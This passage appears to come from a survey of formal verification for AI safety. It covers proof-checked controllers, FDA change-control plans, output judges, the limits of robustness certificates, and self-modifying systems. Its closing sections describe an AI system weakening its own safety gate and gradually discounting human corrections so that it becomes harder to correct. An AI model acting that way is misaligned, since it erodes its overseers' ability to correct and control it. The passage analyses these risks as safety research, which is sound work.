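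A proof has to cover the program that actually runs, not just its source code. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to another program and copies the code that does this into later versions of itself. After the attacker restores the compiler's original source code, the compiler still adds the back door, but nothing in the source shows it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

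Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier. Dalrymple (2024) set out one version in *Safeguarded AI*, for a research programme launched by ARIA, a British government research agency.

In this plan, frontier models (the most capable general AI models) help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit the world model. Other frontier models search for proofs that the probability of serious harm stays below a stated limit. A small, formally verified proof checker then checks any proof they find. Finally, a training process turns a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify, for example by fine-tuning, pruning or distillation.

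The plan therefore requires a proof only for the network that acts in a particular setting, such as one that balances an electricity grid, and not for a whole frontier model. Developers could retrain the frontier models without affecting existing certificates, but each new version of the deployed network would need its own proof unless an earlier proof already covered it.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor of a general AI system must be equally general, so it needs a supervisor too. Using AI to find the proofs also answers part of this argument, because a proof checker can be much simpler than the system that finds the proof. The checker may reject safe systems that come without a proof, but it doesn't have to predict what the proof-finding system will do.

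As with controllers, the proof is only as reliable as the world model. The programme also accepts some estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided their developers use adversarial training. A certificate based on such an estimate would be weaker than a proved bound.

### Medical devices with pre-approved updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve some updates to medical devices in advance. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. In its guidance on AI software, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan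 generally need one.

The FDA's approval of a procedure resembles certifying a region of weights before retraining, but the manufacturer still has to test each new version. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the device is safe for every possible patient. A regulator could add formal certificates to such a procedure where a useful specification exists.

### Harms that nobody can specify

Most harms that a general model could cause have no formal specification. A program can check whether a number is above a limit, but whether a model has obeyed "do not mislead the user" depends on facts, context and what the user already believes. Even Pérez-Acle's theorems concern a forbidden operation named in advance, which he distinguishes from a model of harm.

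Melo and colleagues suggest placing a judge after the model to check every output and replace any it rejects with an approved default, much as REVEL's shield overrides an unsafe action. This guarantees that every output meets the judge's definition of acceptable, however the model is retrained, provided that the model and the judge always finish running. A flawed definition would weaken the guarantee, and Melo and colleagues call defining acceptable outputs the main practical difficulty.

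Dalrymple replies that frontier models could help experts write specifications for particular uses. This is plausible for electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers already use mathematical models. The approach would help much less with open-ended conversation. A developer could still verify a few precise requirements, such as never sending a payment above an agreed limit, without claiming that the whole system is harmless.

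### Certified robustness and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even a valid robustness certificate may provide little security. The certificate doesn't show that the network's answer is correct or that the input is genuine. If an attacker alters an image by more than the certified radius and the network misclassifies it, the altered image can have its own certificate.

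Robustness certificates can even help an attacker by showing where no attack can succeed, which narrows the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Robustness certificates also usually don't cover other threats, such as back doors planted during training or theft of the model.

A specification for a whole region avoids some of these problems. The ACAS Xu proof about distant aircraft, for example, doesn't depend on knowing which inputs are genuine test images. But if someone falsifies the aircraft's sensor readings, the network may follow its specification for a situation that doesn't exist. Certificates need to be part of a wider security system, and developers have to state which attacks the certificates cover.

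### Competitors who do not accept the restriction

Verification can put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors don't have to do it, because customers could leave for a more accurate model. In the image experiments, certified training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 points even at the smaller radii.

Dalrymple proposes making verified systems valuable enough that developers would agree to use them. His programme aims to show that a certified controller can outperform uncertified ones, at least in a narrow field. Using a simple game-theoretic model, he estimates that cooperation becomes reasonable if the safe route takes less than 15 years and provides more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He estimates that people currently expect about 30 years and 3%, and hopes that a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%.

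These figures are assumptions and targets, not measurements. Even if they are right, cooperation would be reasonable only for developers who expect the others to cooperate too, because anyone who left the agreement could still pursue the value the others had given up.

A rule that covers a whole market reduces this problem. All medical device manufacturers who sell in the United States face the FDA's requirements, so they don't normally compete there by ignoring them. But such a rule may not apply to foreign developers or to systems that a company uses only internally.

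### Changes outside the weights

A self-improving system may change its code, tools, memory or training data without changing its weights. The earlier network 2x − 1 is provably positive for x between 0.9 and 1.1, but if new code halves each input before it reaches the network, the output can fall to −0.1. The proof about the network is still true, but the system no longer meets the specification.

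In Wang and colleagues' framework, a system may change its models, its learning algorithm, its architecture, the computer it runs on, or its rule for choosing changes. Limiting each part separately may not limit the whole system. For example, a classifier with fixed weights and an unlimited memory could store every example it sees and look up the answers. The developer therefore needs a limit on everything the combined system can become. Wang and colleagues say it is an open problem to find measures of capacity that remain valid when parts are combined.

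The system must also be unable to weaken its own gate. The gate could be impossible to modify, it could run under outside control, or a second gate could check every change to it. The second gate would then need protection too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved that problem.

In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying system must also remain correctable. They describe a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If it gradually gives the corrections less weight, it can keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. A certificate for its current outputs would not reveal this change, so the specification would also have to cover how the system learns from future corrections.
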